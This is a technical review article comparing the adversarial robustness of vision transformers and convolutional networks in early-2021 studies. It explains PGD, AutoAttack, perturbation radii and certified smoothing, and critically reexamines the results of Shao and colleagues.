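# Early 2021 claims that vision transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks

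## The models, the attacks and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Until 2020, researchers nearly always attacked convolutional networks, because nearly all good image classifiers were convolutional. Late that year, a group at Google published the vision transformer (ViT), which relies on a different mechanism called self-attention. This raised the question of whether the new design was harder to fool.

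Three papers comparing the robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks appeared within days of each other in March 2021. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, concluded that transformers resist attack better. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that transformers offer no extra security against an attacker who has the model's weights. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that with enough pretraining data, transformers were at least as robust as comparable convolutional networks. The three teams used different models and attacks, and the sizes of the image changes they allowed differ by a factor of about 60, so their numbers are hard to interpret without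 knowing how each of these choices affects them.

### How the two architectures process an image

The standard convolutional network in these comparisons is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A convolution slides a small filter, typically 3×3 pixels, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A 50-layer ResNet runs 64 larger filters over a 224×224-pixel image, then passes the result through four stages of convolutions while the grid shrinks from 56×56 positions to 7×7. It then averages over the remaining positions, and a final layer turns the average into 1,000 class scores. A skip connection around each small group of layers adds the group's input back to its output, giving $F(x) + x$, so the layers learn only a correction to their input. Skip connections let the network benefit from added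 depth. Without them, a 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), and adding them cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%.

A ViT starts by cutting the image up. In the version that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, describe, a 224×224 image with patches of 16×16 pixels becomes 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A linear map turns every patch into a vector, the model adds a learned code for the patch's position, and one extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. The "Base" model has 12 layers, each of which applies self-attention and then a small feed-forward network. For self-attention the layer computes a query, a key and a value from every vector and combines them as

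$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Each vector's new content is a weighted average of all the values, and the weights depend on how well its query matches the others' keys. After the last layer the classifier uses only the class token.

A ViT can relate opposite corners of an image in its first layer, while a ResNet can do so only after many convolutions. A ResNet also has built-in assumptions that neighboring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A ViT has to learn most of this from data. ViT-B/16 is the Base size with 16×16-pixel patches, and L stands for Large.

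### Pretraining data and training recipes

ViT needs a lot of training data because it has to learn more from it. Most checkpoints (published sets of trained weights) are pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes and provides the usual test. ImageNet-21k is its public superset, with about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. JFT-300M is a private Google collection of some 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which are wrong. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their Large model did worse than their Base model on ImageNet-1k alone, and that the full benefit of larger models appeared only with JFT-300M.

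DeiT removed the need for the extra data. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the ViT architecture but trained it on ImageNet-1k only, with much lower weight decay and heavy augmentation by random distortions, erased rectangles, and blends of two images and their labels. Some versions add distillation, in which a second extra token learns to reproduce the label given by a trained convolutional network, the teacher. Distillation makes DeiT's predictions more like the teacher's, which matters when comparing the robustness of transformers and convolutional networks. The plain DeiT-B classified 13.3% of images differently from a convolutional network of the teacher's family, compared with 10.2% for the distilled version.

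*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) had already applied to ResNets, which are convolutional, the large-scale pretraining that ViT later received. A BiT model is a ResNet, often a very wide one, that uses group normalization and weight standardization in place of batch normalization. BiT-S was pretrained on ImageNet-1k, BiT-M on ImageNet-21k and BiT-L on JFT-300M.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Largest training set | ImageNet accuracy |
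|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 25M | ImageNet-1k | 76.2% |
| BiT-M, ResNet-152x4 | convolutional | 928M | ImageNet-21k | 85.4% |
| BiT-L, ResNet-152x4 | convolutional | 928M | JFT-300M | 87.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86M | ImageNet-1k | 77.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 307M | ImageNet-21k | 85.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 307M | JFT-300M | 87.8% |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 22M | ImageNet-1k | 79.8% |
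| DeiT-B | transformer | 86M | ImageNet-1k | 81.8% |

The ViT and BiT figures are for models fine-tuned at a higher resolution than the 224 pixels used for the others. An ImageNet-21k ViT differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in architecture, size, training data and training recipe, and any of these could explain a difference in robustness. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are more closely matched, though their training recipes still differ.

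### The attack as an optimization problem

Write $x$ for an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every value at once, each by at most the perturbation radius ε. The allowed images form a box around $x$, called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. A transfer attack computes the change on one model and tries it on another.

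Tiny changes can do so much because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 inputs, so even at ε = 1/255 the output shifts by about 590 times the average weight. The same reasoning gave them the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which treats the loss as linear and takes one full step:

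$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

A real network's loss is curved, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

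$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\right)\right),$$

where Π clips any pixel that has strayed back to within ε of its original value. The same paper put PGD inside the training loop, which is adversarial training. The 2021 comparisons mostly concern undefended models, trained on ordinary images only.

The score is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Mahmood and colleagues attacked only images that the model had first classified correctly, whereas a score over all test images also counts mistakes the model makes without an attack. All three March studies attacked samples of 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for a score near 50%, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is more robust.

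### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If PGD fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the radius, or there may be one that PGD did not find. Gradient masking causes the second outcome on many images because the model's gradients no longer lead the attack to adversarial examples, so the model looks more robust than it is. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a defense can mask gradients by making them wrong or nonexistent, by making them random, or by making them explode or vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

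Even an undefended transformer, which has no component designed to mask gradients, can mask them by accident. The usual loss for PGD is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 would cause this without changing any of its decisions, so a model can appear robust because it is overconfident.

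*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to catch such cases without any tuning by the user. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

The first, APGD with cross-entropy loss, adjusts the step size as it runs. Plain PGD keeps the step size α fixed, and a poor choice stops it from making progress. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

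The second keeps that search and replaces the loss, to guard against vanishing gradients. With $z_y$ for the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_3}$ for the largest and third-largest scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out, so high confidence alone does not protect a model. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries to make the model assign the image to each of nine wrong classes in turn.

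The third attack, FAB, instead searches for the smallest change that alters the class. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, moves onto that surface while staying near the original image, and steps back toward the original after each success. FAB has no step size to set, and rescaling the scores does not affect it, but it needs gradients. *Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), describes an attack that uses no gradients, so misleading ones cannot affect it. It shifts the colors of randomly placed squares and keeps a shift if the model's scores get worse.

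Running all four attacks is useful because each one fails against some defended models. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defended classifier kept 89.5% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted DLR attack. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. For 48 of 49 defended models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10 points. AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that uses it to score more than 120 defenses.

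AutoAttack was meant only as a minimum test, and one of its four attacks, Square Attack, may be somewhat weaker against a ViT than against a convolutional network. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose square-shaped changes partly because of how convolutional filters process images, and they start the search from vertical stripes because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them. The other three attacks use gradients and have no such built-in bias.

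Other checks test for gradient masking directly. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), it is a strong warning sign when gradient-free or transfer attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, because an attacker who knows more should not do worse. Mahmood and colleagues also ran BPDA, an attack that replaces troublesome parts of a network with smooth approximations when it computes gradients, in case self-attention was masking them. Passing such checks does not rule out masking, since Popovic, Paudel and colleagues showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that tests for its five usual symptoms miss some cases.

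### Perturbation size in gray levels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. One step, called a gray level, is 1/255, or about 0.0039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying a radius ε by 255 therefore converts it to gray levels, but only if ε is given on that scale. The best-known picture from Goodfellow and colleagues uses ε = 0.007, which would be 1.8 gray levels on the 0-to-1 scale but is one level on the scale their network uses.

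An 8-bit image file cannot store the changes made by an attack whose radius is below one gray level. At ε = 0.003, or 0.77 of a level, the attack can move a pixel at level 120 to anywhere between about 119.2 and 120.8. Saving the image rounds the pixel either back to 120, which removes the change, or to 119 or 121, which exceeds the limit. At ε = 0.001, every pixel rounds back to its original level. Such an attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network. It is still a legitimate measure of the model's sensitivity, but a poor guide to how the model handles doctored image files.

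The radius can also decide which model wins. Suppose two invented models, A and B, each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. For model A, all 80 images need a change of 1.5 gray levels before the label flips. For model B, 40 images flip at half a level and the other 40 hold out until 6 levels. A perfect attack would then give these robust accuracies:

| Radius ε | Gray levels | Model A | Model B |
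|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 80% | 40% |
| 1/255 | 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0% | 40% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.031 | 7.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.062 | about 16 | 0% | 0% |

A team that tested only at 0.003 would report that A is far more robust, and a team that tested only at 0.01 would report the opposite. A third team that tested only at 0.062 would find both models equally vulnerable, and all three teams would have measured correctly. The ties at the two ends of the table are uninformative because the attack is too weak at 0.001 to separate the models and so strong at 0.062 that any difference has disappeared.

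## Shao and colleagues: the first claim and its PGD results

Shao and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in March 2021 as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers*, later changing "Visual" to "Vision". They called it "the first and comprehensive study" of how robust vision transformers are to adversarial perturbations. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, working independently, had posted their own paper a few days earlier.

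Shao and colleagues' main finding was that vision transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did under white-box and transfer attacks. They credited the "transformer structure rather than the pre-training" for the difference. Fair attacks on a good sample of models are enough to support the comparison, but testing the causal claim also requires checking whether a convolutional network of the same size, trained on the same data in the same way, is still easier to fool.

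A longer version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2022, without the word "first" in its abstract. Shao and colleagues reported that transformers were also more robust than MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches with plain feed-forward layers, and ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows several transformer design choices. They still held that pretraining on larger datasets does little for robustness, but added that the borrowed choices, such as larger filters and cutting the image into patches, help to close the gap. ConvNeXt has no self-attention, so if those choices make it more robust, self-attention cannot fully explain the transformers' lead.

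### The attack and its results

For the PGD tests, Shao and colleagues attacked public checkpoints of undefended models on 1,000 ImageNet images. They ran a white-box attack with 40 gradient steps per image at four radii, from about 0.25 to 2.5 gray levels. The table gives robust accuracy for the transformer ViT-S/16 and for a convolutional network they list as ResNet50-32x4d.

| Radius ε | Gray levels | ViT-S/16 | ResNet50-32x4d | Gap in points |
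|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 55.4% | 28.2% | 27.2 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 24.6% | 3.2% | 21.4 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 10.2% | 1.2% | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6 |

DeiT-S/16, the small transformer trained without extra data, kept 48.9% at the smallest radius. The convolutional model is probably a ResNeXt-50, since the suffix "32x4d" normally denotes a ResNeXt. This ResNet variant splits its filters into groups (here, 32 groups of 4 channels), and the ResNeXt-50 is about as large as the standard ResNet-50.

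With 1,000 images, chance cannot plausibly explain the gaps at the first three radii. The difference is about 13 times its standard error at 0.001 and about 9 times at 0.005. At 0.01, one model still classified 10 attacked images correctly and the other 4, which is too few to tell the models apart.

The size of the advantage depends on how it is measured. In percentage points, it shrinks steadily as the radius grows. As a ratio, it first rises, from 2 at the smallest radius to more than 8 at 0.005, because the ResNet's score there is close to zero. A more stable measure is how much larger the radius must be for the transformer to score as low as the ResNet. The ResNet scores 28.2% at a radius of 0.001, and interpolating between the table's rows puts ViT-S/16 at that score at about 0.0027. The ResNet's 3.2% at 0.003 corresponds to a radius of roughly 0.0075 to 0.009 for ViT-S/16, and its 1.2%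 at 0.005 to a little under 0.01. PGD therefore needed changes roughly two to three times as large to bring the transformer down to the ResNet's scores.

That is a real difference in sensitivity, but it offers little practical protection. Researchers usually test adversarially trained ImageNet models at 4 gray levels, and here PGD already succeeded on at least 99% of images against both models at 2.6. The gap is widest at a radius of 0.001, where the attack is least realistic because saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase such a small change. At 0.005, which allows a change of one whole gray level, the gap is 9 points.

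All of these scores are upper bounds on robustness. Shao and colleagues also ran AutoAttack and checked whether PGD had converged, and those tests help in judging how much of the gap is real.

### Which models were compared

The transformers were mostly much larger than the convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues list ViT-S/16 at 49M parameters and ViT-B/16 at 87M, while most of their convolutional networks have between 2M and 28M. Engineers design 2M-parameter networks for phones, and comparing one with a model 40 times its size is unfair. The models also differ in training data and training recipe, because whoever published each checkpoint chose both.

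Size alone probably does not explain the result. Shao and colleagues found that making a pure transformer bigger or deeper did not reliably make it more robust. DeiT-S/16 is stronger evidence. It has 22M parameters, slightly fewer than a ResNeXt-50, and was trained only on ImageNet-1k. At a radius of 0.001 it still beat the ResNet by 20.7 points, about three quarters of ViT-S/16's lead.

The DeiT-S/16 comparison controls for size and extra data, but not for the training recipe. DeiT's recipe relies on heavy augmentation, while the original ResNet recipe used little more than random crops and mirror images. Augmentation changes where a model places the boundaries between classes, which affects how small a change can push an image across one. Part of the 20.7 points could therefore come from the recipe, and only a convolutional network trained the same way as DeiT would show how much.

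The phrase "rather than the pre-training" is also weak because it implies that structure and pretraining are the only two possible explanations. Shao and colleagues tested convolutional networks that had large-scale pretraining of their own and saw no clear benefit. Even if that result holds, it rules out only pretraining, and the training recipe could still explain the difference in robustness.

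Shao and colleagues got more direct evidence about structure from hybrid models. They found that adding either convolutional blocks or blocks that merge neighboring patches to a transformer raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its robustness. To explain this, they proposed that transformers rely less on high-frequency patterns (detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next) and are therefore less sensitive to perturbations made of such detail.

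### Was ViT-S/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k?

Shao and colleagues list ImageNet-21k as the pretraining data for ViT-S/16. That is doubtful, because the weights came from timm, an open-source library of image models, rather than from the team that invented ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues described only Base, Large and Huge models, and timm's maintainer had designed a small version himself.

According to the library's release notes, in PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*, timm added its first ViT code on October 13, 2020, while training was under way. Weights for the "small" and "base" models followed on October 21, with accuracies of 77.86% and 79.35%. A contributor had trained the base model. On October 26, timm added its first weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, converted from Google's official release, but only for the base and large sizes.

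The notes do not name the small model's training data, so this evidence is circumstantial, but the model's accuracy supports the same conclusion. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-B/16 reached 77.9% when trained only on ImageNet-1k, almost exactly the small model's score, whereas the converted ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining reached 84.2%. Both ViT-B/16 figures are for 384-pixel images. ViT-S/16 was very probably trained only on ImageNet-1k.

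Shao and colleagues give the small model's width, the length of the vector that represents each patch, as 786, but a later entry in Hugging Face's *Changelog* for timm mentions a small model from 2020 with a width of 512 and 8 attention heads. The heads share the width equally, and 786 is not divisible by 8, so it is almost certainly a misprint for 768. The parameter count supports this. Timm's code for the small model specified eight layers of width 768, with feed-forward layers three times as wide, which comes to 49M parameters. A model of width 512 would need at least 15 layers to reach that count. The 49M model is therefore timm's own design, whatever the changelog entry refers to.

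If the pretraining entry is wrong, the correction mostly helps Shao and colleagues. Neither ViT-S/16 nor DeiT-S/16 would have had extra data, so extra data could not explain the lead of either one over the ResNet. But the two models' similar scores could not be used as evidence that pretraining hardly matters, because both would have been trained on the same dataset.

### Why ViT-B/16 scored only 75.7% on clean images

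Shao and colleagues report that the larger ViT-B/16 classified 75.7% of images correctly with no attack. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, report 81.8% for a model of the same name. Sampling error on 1,000 images is a little over one point at this level, so the six-point gap needs another explanation. The 75.7% is also oddly low for an 87M-parameter model, because timm lists 77.86% for its 49M-parameter one.

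A mismatch in input normalization is the most likely cause, though it remains unconfirmed. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a mean μ from each pixel value and divides by a scale $s$:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{s}.$$

Google trained its ViT models with μ and $s$ both equal to 0.5, so that inputs run from −1 to 1. Most other ImageNet models, including DeiT, the usual ResNets and timm's own ViT-S/16, use the average color statistics of ImageNet, with μ around 0.45 and $s$ around 0.225. A test script that applied the ImageNet values to every model would suit all of those but not Google's ViT-B/16, which would receive images with about 2.2 times the contrast of its training images. It would still recognize most of them, but with some loss of accuracy.

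Such a mistake would also distort the attack. A change of ε in a pixel becomes a change of $\varepsilon/s$ at the network's input. At ε = 0.001, that is 0.002 with the correct scale and about 0.0044 with the wrong one. The perturbation would in effect be more than twice as large as intended, and only a factor of two to three separates ViT-S/16 from the ResNet. If the normalization was wrong, the published scores probably make ViT-B/16 look less robust than it is, which would understate the evidence for the paper's conclusion. The comparison between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet would be unaffected.

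Shao and colleagues may instead have used a different checkpoint, but the early timm releases don't include a good candidate. The base model that timm's contributor trained reached 79.35%, and timm's PyPI page lists 84.2% for the converted base model at 384 pixels.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Shao and colleagues reported attack success rates in the first version and gave the same results as robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the success rate, in the journal version. At a radius of 0.001, ViT-S/16's success rate of 44.6% became a robust accuracy of 55.4%. For the ResNet, 71.8% became 28.2%.

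The change of name makes it unclear which images the percentages count. An attack success rate often covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, while robust accuracy usually covers all test images. Under either convention, subtracting one version's figures from 100 gives the other's, so the match between the two versions does not show which convention applies.

The choice affects what 44.6% means. Suppose ViT-S/16 classifies about 78% of the images correctly without an attack. If the score covers all images, about 22 of the 44.6 points are mistakes the model makes without an attack, and PGD flipped only about 29% of the images it had classified correctly. If the score covers only correctly classified images, PGD flipped 44.6% of them.

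Models with similar clean accuracy, such as ViT-S/16, DeiT-S/16 and a ResNeXt-50, rank the same under either convention. The choice matters more for the smallest convolutional networks, which misclassify more clean images. Counting those errors puts these networks several points behind the transformers before any attack.

### The certified results

The journal version added a test that involves no attack. Shao and colleagues used denoised smoothing, which builds a new classifier around an existing one. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, cleans the copies with a separate denoising network, and has the original classifier label them. The new classifier outputs the most common label.

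A mathematical guarantee comes with the vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ on a noisy copy, then no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25, for example, a guaranteed radius of 0.5 requires the winning label on about 97.7% of noisy copies. In practice one estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than with certainty. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the new classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at least that wide.

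At radius 0.5, Shao and colleagues obtained 39.7% for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet50. This radius limits the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, so it is on a different scale from the ε of the PGD tests. A perturbation that moves each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image by ε has an $\ell_2$ length of about 388ε. The certificate therefore covers every PGD-style attack up to ε = 0.0013, or a third of a gray level, which is just above the smallest radius in the PGD tests.

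Certification does not search for adversarial examples, so neither a weak attack nor gradient masking can produce this 13-point gap. But the guarantee applies to the full system of noise, denoiser and vote, not to the bare ViT-S/16 tested with PGD. The certified score depends heavily on how consistently a classifier labels images that still have some noise or blur after denoising. Training with heavy augmentation can improve that consistency in a convolutional network too, so the training recipe could explain the certified gap as well as the PGD gap.

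## Shao and colleagues: how much of the gap survived AutoAttack

Shao and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the same models at the same radii. The table compares robust accuracy for ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d under both attacks, with the gap in percentage points.

| Radius ε | Gray levels | ViT-S/16, PGD | ResNet, PGD | Gap, PGD | ViT-S/16, AutoAttack | ResNet, AutoAttack | Gap, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
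| 0.001 | 0.26 | 55.4% | 28.2% | 27.2 | 48.1% | 13.2% | 34.9 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 24.6% | 3.2% | 21.4 | 6.0% | 0.2% | 5.8 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 10.2% | 1.2% | 9.0 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

AutoAttack widened the gap by almost 8 points at the smallest radius, 0.001, and removed nearly three quarters of it at 0.003. Both changes happened because a stronger attack lowers both models' scores, but neither score can fall below zero. At 0.001 the ResNet still scored 28.2% under PGD, and AutoAttack lowered that by 15.0 points, while ViT-S/16 lost 7.3. At 0.003 PGD had already reduced the ResNet to 3.2%, so almost all of the further drop was in ViT-S/16's score, which fell 18.6 points.

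Measured by radius, the transformer's advantage hardly changed. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a radius between 0.0022 and 0.0027 at which AutoAttack brings ViT-S/16 down to the ResNet's 13.2%. The transformer therefore still needs a change more than twice as large, compared with two to three times as large under PGD. AutoAttack did change the range of radii in which the advantage is visible. Of the four radii, 1.3 gray levels is the smallest that an 8-bit image file could hold, and there the two models differ by half a point.

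The attack success rates that Shao and colleagues report seem to include images the models misclassify without any attack. The paper's first version defines a success as turning a correct prediction into a wrong one, but the numbers from its frequency test fit a count over all test images much better. In that test, Shao and colleagues kept only the coarsest detail of the PGD perturbations and measured how often the filtered versions still succeeded. At a radius of 0.001, the success rates ran from 16.9% to 28.1%, and each of the eight models had a rate only about 1 to 4 points above its error rate without any attack. Perturbations this weak could reach such rates only if the count includes the model's ordinary mistakes. On that reading, AutoAttack at 0.001 made ViT-S/16 misclassify 38% of the images it had classified correctly and made the ResNet misclassify 83%, since both models have 77.6%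 accuracy without an attack.

### Transformers did not behave as one class

ViT-S/16 was one of the most robust transformers in the study. The next table adds other models at a radius of 0.001, ordered by AutoAttack score.

| Model | Type | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 48.9% | 30.2% |
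| SEResNet50 | convolutional | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | transformer | 47.7% | 20.8% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 46.6% | 20.4% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 26.3% | 16.7% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 28.2% | 13.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | transformer | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Swin-S | transformer | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| Swin-T | transformer | 33.5% | 6.8% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 38.7% | 4.3% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 38.8% | 2.4% |

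Swin models compute self-attention only within small windows of the image and shift the windows between layers. T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighboring patches before its transformer layers. SEResNet50 is a ResNet with added blocks that reweight its channels, and VGG16 is an older convolutional network without skip connections.

Every transformer in the table beats VGG16 and ResNet50-32x4d under PGD, but not under AutoAttack. Swin-B goes from 10.6 points above the ResNet to 10.8 below it, and DeiT-B falls just below SEResNet50. DeiT-S, the closer match to the ResNet, keeps most of its lead at this radius, 17.0 points compared with 20.7 under PGD. At a radius of 0.003, its lead is 1 point.

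Shao and colleagues blamed the low scores of Swin and T2T-ViT on local processing and the fine detail it picks up. Their frequency test supports this for T2T-ViT. When they kept only the finer part of each perturbation, the attack's success rate at 0.001 exceeded the ordinary error rate by about 30 points for both T2T-ViT-14 and the ResNet, but by only 7 for ViT-S/16. Local processing cannot explain why DeiT-B scored about half as much as ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack, because DeiT-B has the same global self-attention and no convolutional or merging blocks.

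A second set of AutoAttack results contradicts some of these scores. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack with its default settings on official weights, also at 0.001. Swin-B scored 44.6% and DeiT-B scored 51.1%. DeiT-S scored 51.9%, ResNet-50 25.4% and ResNet-152 39.6%. They concluded that transformers of every family they tried were more robust than convolutional networks of comparable size.

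The two teams' PGD scores for Swin-B and DeiT-B differ by only 6 to 8 points, so most of the disagreement comes from the AutoAttack runs. Neither paper explains this disagreement. Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower scores should be closer to the truth, provided that both teams used equivalent weights and kept within the stated radius. Until someone reruns the test, the collapse of the Swin models is less certain than the small gap at a radius of 0.003, where the two teams roughly agree. At that radius, DeiT-S leads a 50-layer ResNet by 1.0 point in one study and 6.5 in the other. Bai and colleagues later used AutoAttack to compare a transformer and a ResNet of equal size and accuracy.

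### One architecture, four ways of training it

Four of the models Shao and colleagues tested share the ViT-B/16 architecture, except that the distilled version has one extra token. They differ in their training.

| ViT-B/16 trained as | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% | 0.3% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
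| DeiT-B with distillation | 81.8% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 3.4% |
| ViT-B with sharpness-aware minimization | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 26.0% |

At 0.001, the scores span 39.4 points, more than the 34.9-point gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet. At 0.003, they span 25.7 points, while the gap between those two models is 5.8 points. The ViT-B score may be too low because of the suspected normalization mistake, but it is neither the highest nor the lowest score in the range.

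At each update, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors weights that still work well after small changes. Unlike adversarial training, the method never alters an image. It may still help against attacks because the first layer multiplies pixels by weights, so a model that tolerates small changes in its weights probably tolerates some change in the pixels. The resulting model had the highest AutoAttack score in the study at an attack radius of 0.003, without large-scale pretraining or strong augmentation.

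The distilled DeiT-B scored 42.7%, more than twice the plain version's 20.4%. Distillation also raised the small version's score from 30.2% to 43.1% and the tiny version's from 23.4% to 31.1%. This training choice left the transformer layers and the training images unchanged. The gains fit poorly with the idea that convolutional features make a model fragile, because the teacher is a convolutional network. The student may copy the teacher's labels without copying its sensitivity to fine detail.

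Matching models by size and pretraining would answer the criticism that *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) makes of early comparisons, but it would not be enough here, because the plain and distilled DeiT-B already match on both. Shao and colleagues did not test a convolutional network trained with distillation or sharpness-aware minimization, so their tables cannot show how much of the 34.9 points is due to the architecture.

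Later work found a similarly wide range under a different attack. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial patches on four transformers fine-tuned to decide whether a picture shows a person. An adversarial patch changes a small region of the image, and the change need not be subtle. All four transformers are Base-size models that divide images into 16×16-pixel squares. The attack succeeded on 40.0% of images against a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k and on 99.97% against one pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images.

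### Had the attacks converged?

Shao and colleagues argued in an appendix that poorly optimized attacks do not explain the transformers' lead. They plotted the cross-entropy loss reached by PGD against the number of steps for ViT-S/16 and ResNet18 at radii of 0.01 and 0.03. The transformer's loss leveled off at a much lower value. They also plotted robust accuracy against the number of steps. For a wider set of models, they showed that robust accuracy falls to zero as the radius and number of steps grow.

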